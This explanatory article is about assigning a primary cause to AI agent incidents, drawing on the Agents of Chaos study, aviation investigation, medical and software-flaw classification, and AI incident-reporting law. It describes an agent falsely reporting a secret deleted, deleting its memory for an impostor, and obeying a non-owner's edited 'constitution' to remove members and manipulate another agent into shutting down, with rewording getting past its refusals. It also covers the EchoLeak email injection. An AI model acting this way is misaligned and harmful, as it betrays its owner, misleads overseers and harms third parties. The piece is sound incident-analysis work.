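# Choosing a primary cause when an AI agent's failure has several causes

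## How can one agent failure have several causes?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) chooses actions, carries them out through tools, and acts on the results. The tools may be an email account, a web browser, or a shell, which lets a program give the computer commands directly. An agent's mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's. Christoph Riedl, a professor of information systems, told Northeastern University's news service that a misunderstanding on the ChatGPT website does no harm, because the user can say so and ask again. An agent that misreads a request may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone looks.

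Most software for running agents keeps a trace, the sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. After an incident, an occasion on which the agent's actions did harm or could easily have done it, a reviewer uses the trace to work out what happened and writes a record. Most incidents have more than one contributing factor, meaning a condition or event that made the harm possible, more likely or worse. Many incident forms and catalogues call for a primary cause, the one contributing factor that the reviewer names first in the record or counts the incident under.

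### Three mechanisms

Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The source may be a web page, an email, a document or the agent's own memory. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page containing a line that tells any program reading it to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. If the agent forwards the emails, it has followed an injected prompt.

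Poor self-knowledge means that the agent misjudges its own abilities, its state, its instructions or the effects of its actions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Ash that reset its email software to get rid of a secret and then reported that the secret had been deleted. Anyone with access to the underlying data could still have recovered it.

Authority confusion means that an agent wrongly treats someone as having the right to command it. An agent's owner has that right, and anyone else who can talk to the agent is a non-owner. In another episode of the same study, a non-owner changed their display name on Discord, the group-chat service where the agents worked, to "Chris", the name of the researcher who owned Ash. In the channel where Ash and the non-owner had already been talking, Ash detected the mismatch, because a Discord account keeps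 its user ID when the name changes, and refused. The non-owner then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange. Ash accepted the name there and, on the impostor's instructions, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings.

### The *Agents of Chaos* study

Those examples come from two weeks in February 2026, when twenty AI researchers talked to live agents and tried to make them fail. The six agents were on two Discord servers. Each ran on its own virtual machine under OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All had email, storage that persisted between sessions and unrestricted shell access, and they could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

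Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies, plus five more in which their attacks failed. On the website *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira (2026) sorts the sixteen into ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one concrete example, and did not try to estimate how often they happen.

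Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to three things the agents lacked. The first was a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom else it deals with, and what it owes to each. Without it, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The second was a self-model. For instance, the agents turned brief conversational requests into background processes with no stopping condition, and reported success. The paper places this gap on a six-level scale of autonomy from L0 to L5. The agents took actions suited to L4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had the understanding of L2. A system at L2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks but cannot recognise when it should hand over to a human. The third thing they lacked was a reliable private space for deliberation, and they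 often lost track of which channels other people could see.

The rest of the diagnosis concerns the language model itself, which processes both instructions and data as tokens, or fragments of text. Nothing in the tokens reliably distinguishes a command from a passage that merely contains one. The authors therefore call prompt injection a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

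A missing stakeholder model roughly corresponds to authority confusion, a missing self-model to poor self-knowledge, and mixed tokens to prompt injection, but these causes overlap in the paper. It treats the token problem as part of the stakeholder problem, since an agent that cannot tell a command from data also cannot authenticate who gave the command. The diagnosis is also an interpretation of the cases, with no comparison group of agents that had the missing models, so it can help explain the failures but cannot settle which deficiency did the most damage in any one of them.

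### The worked case

Case Study 10 in the paper, "Agent Corruption", shows the difficulty. On 11 February a non-owner, named Negev in the paper, proposed to Ash that they write a constitution together, a set of rules for how Ash should manage the Discord server. They kept the text in a GitHub Gist, a web document that Negev could keep editing, and Ash saved the link in its memory file, which carries information from one session to the next.

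Negev then changed the document, adding "holidays" on which the constitution prescribed special conduct. The entry for "Agents' Security Test Day" directed Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. Another holiday allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without permission. Negev also planted a table of "banned members" that listed alleged offences, such as violence or privacy violations, beside their names. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie Shapira, the study's first author.

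In the original version of *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, Ash "readily complied" with the holidays. According to the revised text on the study's website, Ash refused roughly half the time. After a refusal, Negev reworded the rule, sometimes drawing on the reasons Ash had given, and tried again, and Ash eventually complied in all cases. The original account made the editable document seem nearly enough to cause the failure, but the corrected one shows that it also took a person willing to keep rewriting the document.

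A question about causes needs a fixed effect, so let the harm be the removal of members from the server. Six factors contributed to it:

1. The deployment gave Ash broad tools in a channel shared with non-owners.
2. Ash agreed to write rules for itself with a non-owner.
3. Ash stored in memory a link to a document that the non-owner could still edit, and did not track who could change its rules.
4. The non-owner added instructions to the document.
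5. Ash obeyed them, for example by removing members from the server.
6. No check stood between the decision and the action.

The numbering is a reconstruction, since Shapira and colleagues tell the case as a narrative and do not divide it into factors or rank them. Verbs such as "agreed" and "obeyed" describe what Ash wrote and did and imply nothing about an inner life. Shapira and colleagues follow the same convention.

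The evidence for the six factors is uneven. Factors 2, 4 and 5 are events the paper reports directly. Factor 1 rests on the paper's description of the set-up and on an inference that Ash's Discord account had the power to remove members, since Ash did remove some. For factor 3, the paper directly reports the stored link, but the failure to track who could change the rules comes from its discussion, where the authors fault the agent's insufficient ability to detect that a non-owner was updating them.

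Factor 6, the missing approval step, has the weakest support. The account of Case Study 10 doesn't mention an approval step, and Shapira writes that all six agents acted "with no per-action human approval". Ash's own refusals were a kind of check, but rewording got past them. Factor 6 is also an absence, which makes it awkward as a cause because the list of absent safeguards is endless. It belongs on the list because approval steps are a familiar safeguard that someone could have switched on.

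The list of causes depends on which harm is being explained. Ash also sent the constitution's link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for, although nothing in the document and no one on Discord had prompted it to. Factor 4 did not contribute to this. A reviewer who files "the constitution attack" as a single incident therefore groups together harms that do not share all their causes.

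### Was the deployment itself the mistake?

One objection treats factor 1 as nearly the whole cause. OpenClaw's developers describe their product as a personal assistant with one trusted operator for each gateway, the program that links the model to its channels and tools. Their security guidance excludes "one shared gateway/agent used by mutually untrusted or adversarial users" from what they support. They advise anyone who lets several untrusted people message an agent with tools to treat all those people as sharing the agent's authority. They usually close prompt injection reports without action unless the reporter shows that the attack got past a boundary such as a login, a policy or a sandbox. By default, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

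This wording dates from May 2026, some months after the study, and OpenClaw's newer guidance is to run a separate, isolated gateway for each tenant. Shapira and colleagues do not dispute the substance. They write in the revised text that their set-up did not implement OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call the set-up "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

If the developers are right about how to read such a deployment, authority confusion is barely a cause of this failure. Whoever opened the channel to Negev had in effect already given Negev the use of Ash's tools, and Ash did not mistake a boundary, because the software set none. This is a fair objection to blaming the model alone, but it has less bearing on the other factors. An agent with one user and a private channel can still save a link to a page that a stranger controls, read new instructions there and carry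 them out. Factors 3, 4 and 5 could all occur in a deployment that followed the advice exactly, although the stranger would need another way to get the link into the agent's memory.

### Why the mechanisms are hard to separate

Factor 3 can plausibly be read as poor self-knowledge, because Ash did not keep track of what its governing instructions were or how they could change, or as confusion about authority, because Ash gave a non-owner an ongoing right to make its rules.

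Poor self-knowledge and authority confusion could each have occurred without the other. If Ash had saved a copy of the constitution instead of a link, Negev's later edits would not have affected the saved rules, but a non-owner would still have helped write them, so the authority problem would remain. If Ash had saved the link but only Chris could edit the page, Ash might have been just as unable to say who could change its rules, but no non-owner could have exploited that. In the real case both conditions held. The trace is the same whichever label the reviewer picks, but the repairs differ. The repair for poor self-knowledge might be to record the source and version of every document that governs the agent, while the repair for authority confusion might be to accept rules only from the owner.

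Factor 5 involves all three mechanisms. Ash followed text from an outside document as an instruction, which is prompt injection. The text expressed the wishes of Negev, a non-owner who also sent the chat messages that prompted Ash to act on it. Ash carried out those wishes as if Negev had the right to command it. Ash also applied the document's rules as its own constitution without detecting that they had changed since it helped write them.

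It is unclear how much authority Ash had to ban people. According to the paper, Ash was asked to enforce the bans "as the server owner", which seems to cast Ash as the owner. In a separate episode, Case Study 7, a researcher had pressed Ash to leave the server, and Chris intervened, telling Ash "This is your server" and that it should kick whoever wanted it out. If Chris wrote that before 11 February, Ash had some real authority from its real owner to remove people, and the mistake was to take the names from Negev. A reviewer who saw only the trace of the bans would not know about Chris's message.

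One agent failure can have several causes because the categories describe different aspects of it. "Prompt injection" describes how a piece of text came to act as an instruction. "Poor self-knowledge" means the agent got something wrong about itself, and "authority confusion" means it got something wrong about another person. A single act can fit all three descriptions, much as one road accident can involve a wet road and a tired driver. People filling in a form that offers these causes as alternatives have to choose one even when several apply.

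### How causes combine

Even a reviewer who has sorted out the labels still needs to know how the factors worked together, and there are several possibilities.

Factors may add up. Each additional factor then makes the harm more probable or more severe, but none is decisive. The wording of the holidays was probably one such factor. The authors report that Ash's response depended on how Negev worded an instruction as well as on the behaviour it called for, and they suggest that a holiday was less likely to arouse suspicion than the same conduct written as an explicit rule.

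Factors may instead enable one another, so that *H* needs both *A* and *B*. The stored link and the later edits worked this way. Without a live link in memory, Ash would have had no reason to open the page Negev edited, unless Negev had sent the address again. If Negev had not edited the page, the link would have led to harmless rules. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the removals each factor caused, since neither would have caused any alone.

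Alternatively, each factor may have been enough by itself, so that *H* follows from *A* or from *B*. This is called overdetermination, and removing only one of the factors would not prevent *H*. Case Study 10 may be an example. In Case Study 2, agents listed directories, created files and ran other shell commands for almost anyone who asked, as long as the request did not look overtly harmful. So Ash might have removed a member if Negev had asked politely, even without the constitution. If so, authority confusion was sufficient, and the injection was a second sufficient cause.

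There is some evidence on the other side. In Case Study 12, a researcher named Sam tried to manipulate an agent, which the study's website identifies as Ash, with hidden code, instructions in a photograph of a corkboard, and more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags. The agent refused all of these crude attempts, so the slower approach, through a document it had helped to write, may well have been necessary. But Sam was asking for different things, such as spreading false alarms to other agents, and the study doesn't compare a plain request to remove someone with the same request backed by the constitution. Whether the two routes enabled each other or would each have been enough is an open question that can't be answered from the trace alone.

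### Five meanings of "primary cause"

Shapira and colleagues leave the question of responsibility open. Of the incident in which Ash reset its email software at a non-owner's request, they ask who was at fault, and they list the non-owner, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework and the company that trained the model. The answer, they write, differs depending on whether one approaches it through psychology, philosophy or law. Fault and cause are separate matters, but "primary cause" has the same trouble. Reviewers use the phrase in at least five senses, and in the worked case these lead to different factors:

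- The earliest cause is the factor that came first in time. That is factor 1, since the deployment was in place before Negev wrote a word. A reviewer who begins where the trace of the conversation begins will say factor 2.
- The closest cause is the one with the least between it and the harm. Here it is factor 5, Ash's obedience, with the missing check of factor 6 right beside it.
- A necessary cause is one without which the harm would not have happened, which is what lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test. Several factors probably pass. Ash could not have removed anyone without the power to do so, and it had no list of names to act on until Negev supplied one.
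- The cause largest in effect is the factor that did most to raise the probability or the severity of the harm. Finding it takes measurements of how often Ash complies with and without each factor. The only figure available is the refusal rate of roughly half, and that comes from informal attempts in which Negev kept changing the wording.
- The cause most worth fixing is the one whose removal would prevent the most future harm for the effort. This depends on who is going to do the fixing. Chris could have closed the channel to non-owners or required approval before Ash removed anyone. OpenClaw's developers could change a default setting, and the company that trains the model could work on its resistance to planted instructions. Negev's edits were necessary on almost any account, yet they are a poor candidate here, because a defender cannot count on the next attacker to hold back.

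## What is a primary cause used for?

The phrase "primary cause" has several senses partly because people use it for different purposes. An engineer uses it to decide what to repair, an analyst to count failures by category, a compliance officer to file a report, and a lawyer to work out who owes money. A label that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. Reporting systems also differ in purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews the literature and nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes the policy goal among seven dimensions of their design.

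### Repairing, counting, reporting and paying

Someone has to choose which repair to make first, but the best first repair need not address the largest cause. Once Ash had begun removing people from the server, the quickest remedy was probably to take away its power to do so, whatever the largest cause was. That would have left the link to Negev's document in Ash's memory, and Ash could still have followed the document's instructions to email other agents. To choose the next repair, Chris would need the whole list of factors, including who could change each one and how fast.

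A single label makes incidents easy to count, because each incident falls into one category and the categories add up to the total. It works less well when causes occur together. Suppose ten incidents each involve both prompt injection and authority confusion, and reviewers file six under injection and four under authority confusion. The resulting table puts authority confusion at 40% of incidents, although it was present in all ten, and doesn't show that the two causes ever coincide. If reviewers tag every factor instead, the figures are correct for each cause and for the pair. The only drawback is that the percentages add up to more than 100.

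Single labels can also be too coarse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A taxonomy without that context might give both accidents the same harm and the same technical cause. A list of tags is better for counting, if reviewers apply the tags consistently.

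A reporting duty usually depends on whether the AI system was a cause of a listed harm. The answer can be yes, no or probably, and nobody has to rank the causes to reach it. Once the duty applies, the authority generally wants the chain of events rather than a single cause.

Liability for damages falls on people and companies, not on a mechanism such as "prompt injection". A court may divide the damages among several defendants, so it needs to know what each of them did. Insurers sometimes need a single cause, when a policy covers one kind of cause and excludes another. Regulators who fine companies under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, have to weigh many circumstances. These include the gravity of the infringement, whether it was intentional or negligent, the operator's degree of responsibility, and anything the operator did to reduce the harm, according to the amended text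 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### How air accident investigators word their findings

People in aviation have argued for years over whether to name a cause. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. ICAO (2015) says the sole objective of an investigation is prevention and requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate from it.

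The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) quotes Annex 13's definitions of both terms in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023). Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions, alone or combined, that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. Each definition ends by stating that identifying a cause or contributing factor does not assign fault. The second definition is easier to meet, because a contributing factor only has to have made the accident more probable or its consequences more severe. In the worked case, calling the planted rules "holidays" might well count as a contributing factor, though few people would say that it led to the removals.

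According to IFALPA's summary, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, the final report of an investigation gives "causes and/or contributing factors", including both immediate and systemic ones. The "and/or" lets each country report causes, contributing factors or both, and the United States and Australia have chosen differently.

In the United States, federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. The law also bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which keeps the finding separate from decisions about payment. The Board's statement of probable cause is normally short, but it can cover a lot.

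The NTSB's 2019 report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a useful example because a machine was driving. In March 2018 a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing failures at Uber's self-driving division, which had not adequately assessed safety risks, overseen operators effectively, or adequately countered their complacency about the automation. The Board traced all of these to the company's inadequate safety culture. It listed two further factors last, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

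The statement begins with the human failure nearest to the crash, then turns to the company, and ends with the conduct of the pedestrian and the state. Even the first finding combines a failure with the reason for it. The statement omits the software's error, which the Board covered in the body of the report. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The order reflects a judgement that the operator's task was to catch such errors.

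A finding on the worked case in the same style might give the probable cause as Ash's removal of members at a non-owner's request, because it treated a document that the non-owner could edit as its own rules. The contributing factors would be the decision to let non-owners talk to an agent with such powers and the lack of an approval step. From the same facts, another reviewer could name the deployment as the probable cause and Ash's compliance as a contributing factor.

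The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) avoids the word "cause". Its reports sort findings into "contributing factors", "other factors that increase risk" and "other findings". IFALPA names Argentina, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay as countries that have also dropped "cause" or never used it. The ATSB counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The last condition lets an investigator trace a factor back to the one behind it. An ATSB-style report on the worked case could list all six factors without ranking them. It could also record Ash's freedom to send email without approval as a factor that increased risk, since it played no part in the removals but could easily cause harm in future.

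### The case for and against a single finding

The wording was already in dispute when ICAO's secretariat brought a paper, *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), to a meeting in Montréal to review the use of "cause" in place of "contributing factors". Fifteen years later, the pilots' federation was still asking ICAO to remove the word "cause".

The federation complains that the section headed "causes" is often the only part of a report that the media read. A final report can run to hundreds of pages, yet the public comes away thinking that a few easily avoided errors explain the accident. The federation also argues that calling a pilot's decision a cause gives that one act too much weight and always implies blame, even if the definition says otherwise, and that blame makes it harder to work out what to change. It offers no measurements of this effect, and it represents the people such findings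 often name. The Tempe statement still illustrates the danger, because a reader who stopped after the opening finding would learn that the operator was distracted but not that the company had put her alone in the car with an unfinished system.

Media coverage can also be a reason to keep a short finding. If people will read only one paragraph, it is better for the investigators to write it than for a journalist to pick one of forty findings. A single finding also simplifies statistics, as noted above, and makes it harder to avoid acting. When a list gives thirty factors equal weight, the people responsible for each one can blame someone else.

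Changing the word solves less than the federation hopes. A reporter in a hurry may still treat the first contributing factor listed as the cause. ICAO's definition is also broad enough to cover any safeguard that might have helped, so investigators still have to choose what to include. The compound statement seems to be a fair compromise, because it puts the findings in order without dropping the later ones. It fails when someone copies it into a database with room for only the first finding. The Tempe crash would then be recorded as an operator error, and the worked case as either "prompt injection" or "authority confusion", depending on who copied it.

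### What AI rules require

The EU has two reporting regimes for serious AI incidents. One covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Their developers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which commits them to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. The initial report is due within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

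The initial report must include the chain of events but need not include a root cause analysis. The signatory must provide that analysis by the final report, which is due no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved, with updates at least every four weeks in between. The analysis must cover the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safety measures that failed or were bypassed. The code does not prescribe a method or require the signatory to rank the factors.

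The other regime is Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

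The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count, so if a system misreads a medical image and a physician relies on it and harms the patient, the system is a cause even though the physician acted last. The draft excludes harms that result from wrong and unexpected use, but includes those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider whose agent failed in a shared channel might therefore argue, as OpenClaw's developers could, that nobody was supposed to deploy it that way, and an authority might reply that such deployment was foreseeable.

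Article 73 appears to be in force but to apply to little until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendments do not list Article 73 among the provisions they postpone. They do postpone the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidance was still a draft in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), although the Commission had published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk in November 2025.

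California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to name a cause.

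None of these regimes requires a primary cause, and the worked case would very probably trigger none of them, since removing researchers from a chat server is not among the harms they list. But any reviewer could borrow a rule from Article 73, which requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of what to look for. In the worked case, the obvious repair is to wipe Ash's memory file, but that would also destroy the evidence that Ash had stored the link, so Chris should copy the file first.

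### Matching causes to records

The EU's code leaves open how to do a root cause analysis, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a method. Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's slip. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

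System factors are development choices that stay the same wherever the agent runs, including the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion. They are how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received, including injected prompts. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked an input, misunderstood it, chosen a poor action, or carried out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a category for analysis and do not assume that agents think as people do.

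Cognitive errors lie closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups, so the framework treats the groups as a causal chain and has no place to name a primary cause. When a factor fits more than one group, the paper recommends recording it wherever that best helps someone find a remedy.

The framework is most useful for linking each group to the records that could confirm or rule it out. The table applies the framework to the removal of members from the server.

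| Group | Suspected cause in the worked case | Records that test it | What a reviewer could not tell without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | No check between Ash's decision and the removal | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs | Whether an approval step existed and someone had switched it off |
| Contextual factors | A non-owner's requests and edits, and Ash's power to remove people | User prompts, the web text given to the model, tool permissions | Who asked for the bans, and which version of the document Ash had read |
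| Cognitive errors | Ash treated the edited rules as binding | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, with timestamps | Whether Ash missed the edit, or registered it and complied anyway |

Suppose a reviewer had only Discord's record of the removals and the document as it stood afterwards. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a Gist, so the reviewer could recover what Negev wrote and when, but could not tell whether Ash opened the page before each removal or acted on a chat message alone. The reviewer also could not see Ash's refusals or the rewordings that got past them.

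Ezell and colleagues found the same gap with a real product. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers found and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. From public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor (the scaffolding did not filter the input or the output) and a contextual factor (the email), but they could only suggest possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. Better separation of commands from data would help with the first error, while the second calls for training the model to refuse.

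Reasoning traces, the text some models write while working towards an answer, are the most direct evidence on that point. They are not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action. They may also contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who request them.

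A developer that waits until the final report is due to start its root cause analysis may find that the logs no longer exist. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

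## Should the reviewer name the earliest cause or the one closest to the harm?

When a record has room for only one cause, reviewers tend to pick one from either end of the chain of events. Some go back to the first moment when someone could have prevented the harm. Others name whatever is closest to the harm or to the agent's decision to act. Doctors, software engineers and judges faced this choice long before AI agents existed, and researchers who label agent failures now use versions of both approaches.

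### The earliest controllable point

The earliest controllable point is the first event in the chain that a stated party could have prevented or corrected with what it knew and was able to do. The phrase covers a family of rules rather than one standard method. The rules differ in detail, but a reviewer can apply most of them with roughly this procedure:

1. State the harm and list the events that led to it in order of time.
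2. Name the party under review, such as the agent, its owner or the developer of its software.
3. Mark every event that this party could have stopped with the knowledge and powers it had at the time.
4. Cross out any error that somebody later repaired, if the repair removed its effect.
5. Name the earliest marked event that still leads to the harm.

The choice of party matters because different parties control different things. An owner can close a channel to strangers, while the agent can only refuse their requests.

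The condition about knowledge guards against hindsight. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical version of it in a benchmark that sets agents tasks such as planning a trip while traffic, weather and opening hours change. When a run fails, the language models that diagnose it must distinguish between what the agent observed, what it could have looked up at that moment, and what appears only in the benchmark's own records, which the agent could not consult. For example, an agent that never checked whether a restaurant had closed could have found out with one query.

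The condition that the error was not repaired is just as important. Suppose an agent deletes a file, restores it from a backup, and an hour later sends a client the wrong attachment. The deletion came first but contributed nothing to the harm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) deliberately omits this condition. Its annotators read models' step-by-step solutions to problems and marked the earliest false statement, even if the model later repaired it or a different mistake was more directly responsible for the wrong answer. This is a sensible way to find where reasoning first goes wrong, but the paper distinguishes it from finding the cause of the final answer.

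### Death certificates and software flaws

The best-known rule for choosing an early cause comes from medicine. WHO's *Cause of death* page defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events" leading directly to death. For deaths from accidents or violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The 1948 conference that revised the international classification of diseases agreed to use the underlying cause for the main tables of mortality statistics.

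Suppose a woman trips on the stairs and breaks her hip. While she is confined to bed, a blood clot forms, travels to her lungs and kills her. The clot is the closest cause of her death, but the fall is the underlying cause. According to a certification guide from INED, the French institute for demographic studies, Part I of the death certificate describes the chain of events in chronological order, and Part II lists other important conditions and risk factors. If the woman also had heart disease that made the clot harder to survive, the doctor could put it in Part II.

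Public health is the reason for choosing the start of the chain. According to an older version of the WHO page, effective interventions prevent death by breaking the chain of events that leads to it. If a health ministry counted only final events, such as blood clots and heart failure, it would learn little about the falls that can lead to them. Counting falls lets the ministry see where to pay for handrails, which prevent both the fracture and the clot.

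This precedent supports naming the earliest cause, but not requiring that someone could have controlled it. An inherited disease, for example, can be the underlying cause of a death that nobody could have prevented. The medical rule also defines how far back the doctor should go, so it avoids a difficulty that agent reviewers face. The doctor goes back as far as the disease, the injury or the circumstances of the accident. If someone died after falling on the stairs, the doctor would not go on to blame the landlord for a broken light.

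The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware flaws, uses a similar idea. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* describes a chain as two or more weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. The weakness that creates the conditions is "primary" to the next, which is "resultant" from it.

The standard example begins with an integer overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the space that stores it and wraps round to a small or negative value. A program might try to reserve 4 bytes for each of 1,073,741,825 items. It needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but a 32-bit number can only go up to 4,294,967,295, so the calculation wraps round to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, writes far more, and overwrites adjacent memory. This last error is a buffer overflow, which is often what an attacker exploits. The integer overflow is primary to the buffer overflow.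 The pair is common enough to have its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-680*, which adds that chains can involve more than two weaknesses.

In this catalogue, "primary" describes a flaw's position in a chain, not its type. GCVE's *CWE 190*, a copy of the catalogue's record for integer overflow, lists the flaw as both primary and resultant. It is primary when it leads to a buffer overflow, and resultant when it follows from an earlier flaw, such as a failure to check the number a user typed.

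In agent failures, prompt injection and confusion about authority can occur in either order. When Ash let Negev help write its constitution, the confusion about authority came first and made Ash more likely to treat Negev's later text as an instruction. If a web page contained an injected line stating that its author is the agent's administrator, the injection would come first and cause the confusion. A reviewer who always named prompt injection as the primary cause when it was present would get the order wrong in one of these cases.

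### The decisive error in a trace

Researchers have formally defined the search for an early cause in failed agent runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. For each run, a labeller must name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made its decisive error.

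Write $\tau$ for the trace of a run, and let $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Now replace the action that agent $i$ took at step $t$ with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new trace $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The original action was a decisive error if the change turns failure into success:

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

A run can contain several such errors. If $C(\tau)$ is the set of them all, the labeller should choose the earliest:

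$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

For example, an agent copies the wrong date from an email at step 4 and books a hotel for that date at step 9. Using the right date at either step would have made the booking correct, so both errors are decisive and the formula gives the earlier one, step 4. The definition assumes that correcting some single step would have prevented the failure.

*DCFA* (2026) proposes a method for automatically finding the decisive error, and justifies this target by calling it the most actionable point for repair. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also targets the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

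The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their human annotators do not quite match the formula. Annotators first chose one agent, then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. Suppose one agent makes a small decisive error at step 4 and another makes a glaring one at step 20. The formula gives step 4, but an annotator following the instructions could well choose step 20. The labels therefore combine time order with a judgement about seriousness.

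Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look instead for the first unrecoverable failure, meaning the earliest one from which the agents did not recover. Annotators identified it in 170 failed runs after marking every failure they could find, including those the agents recovered from. Some rule is necessary because a run can contain many failures. The 44 runs from one system, Magentic-One, contained 295, and the annotators marked 22 in a single run.

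One of the runs also appears in Who&When, which labels it differently. The agents had to find information in research papers. At step 3 WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, could not access the documents, and Who&When puts the decisive error there. WebSurfer failed again at step 17. The Orchestrator, which directs the other agents, then switched the work to FileSurfer, which is better suited to handling files. FileSurfer downloaded a paper, but at step 33 it tried to open it at a location that did not exist. The run never recovered, so Barke and colleagues name step 33.

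They present this as a mistake in the older label, but step 3 may well be decisive under the formula. If WebSurfer had opened the documents at once, the Orchestrator might never have needed FileSurfer, and the error at step 33 might never have happened. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a correction would have saved the run, while Barke and colleagues ask whether the run had already recovered without one. Step 33 is the better answer for someone who wants to know what finally stopped the work, but someone trying to make web access more reliable would also want to know about step 3.

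"Unrecoverable" is also ambiguous. The annotators' definition refers to a failure from which the agent does not recover, but the discussion of this example describes recovery as impossible, though FileSurfer could presumably have listed the files in its folder and found the paper. The first meaning is easier to apply because the trace shows whether an agent recovered but not whether it could have.

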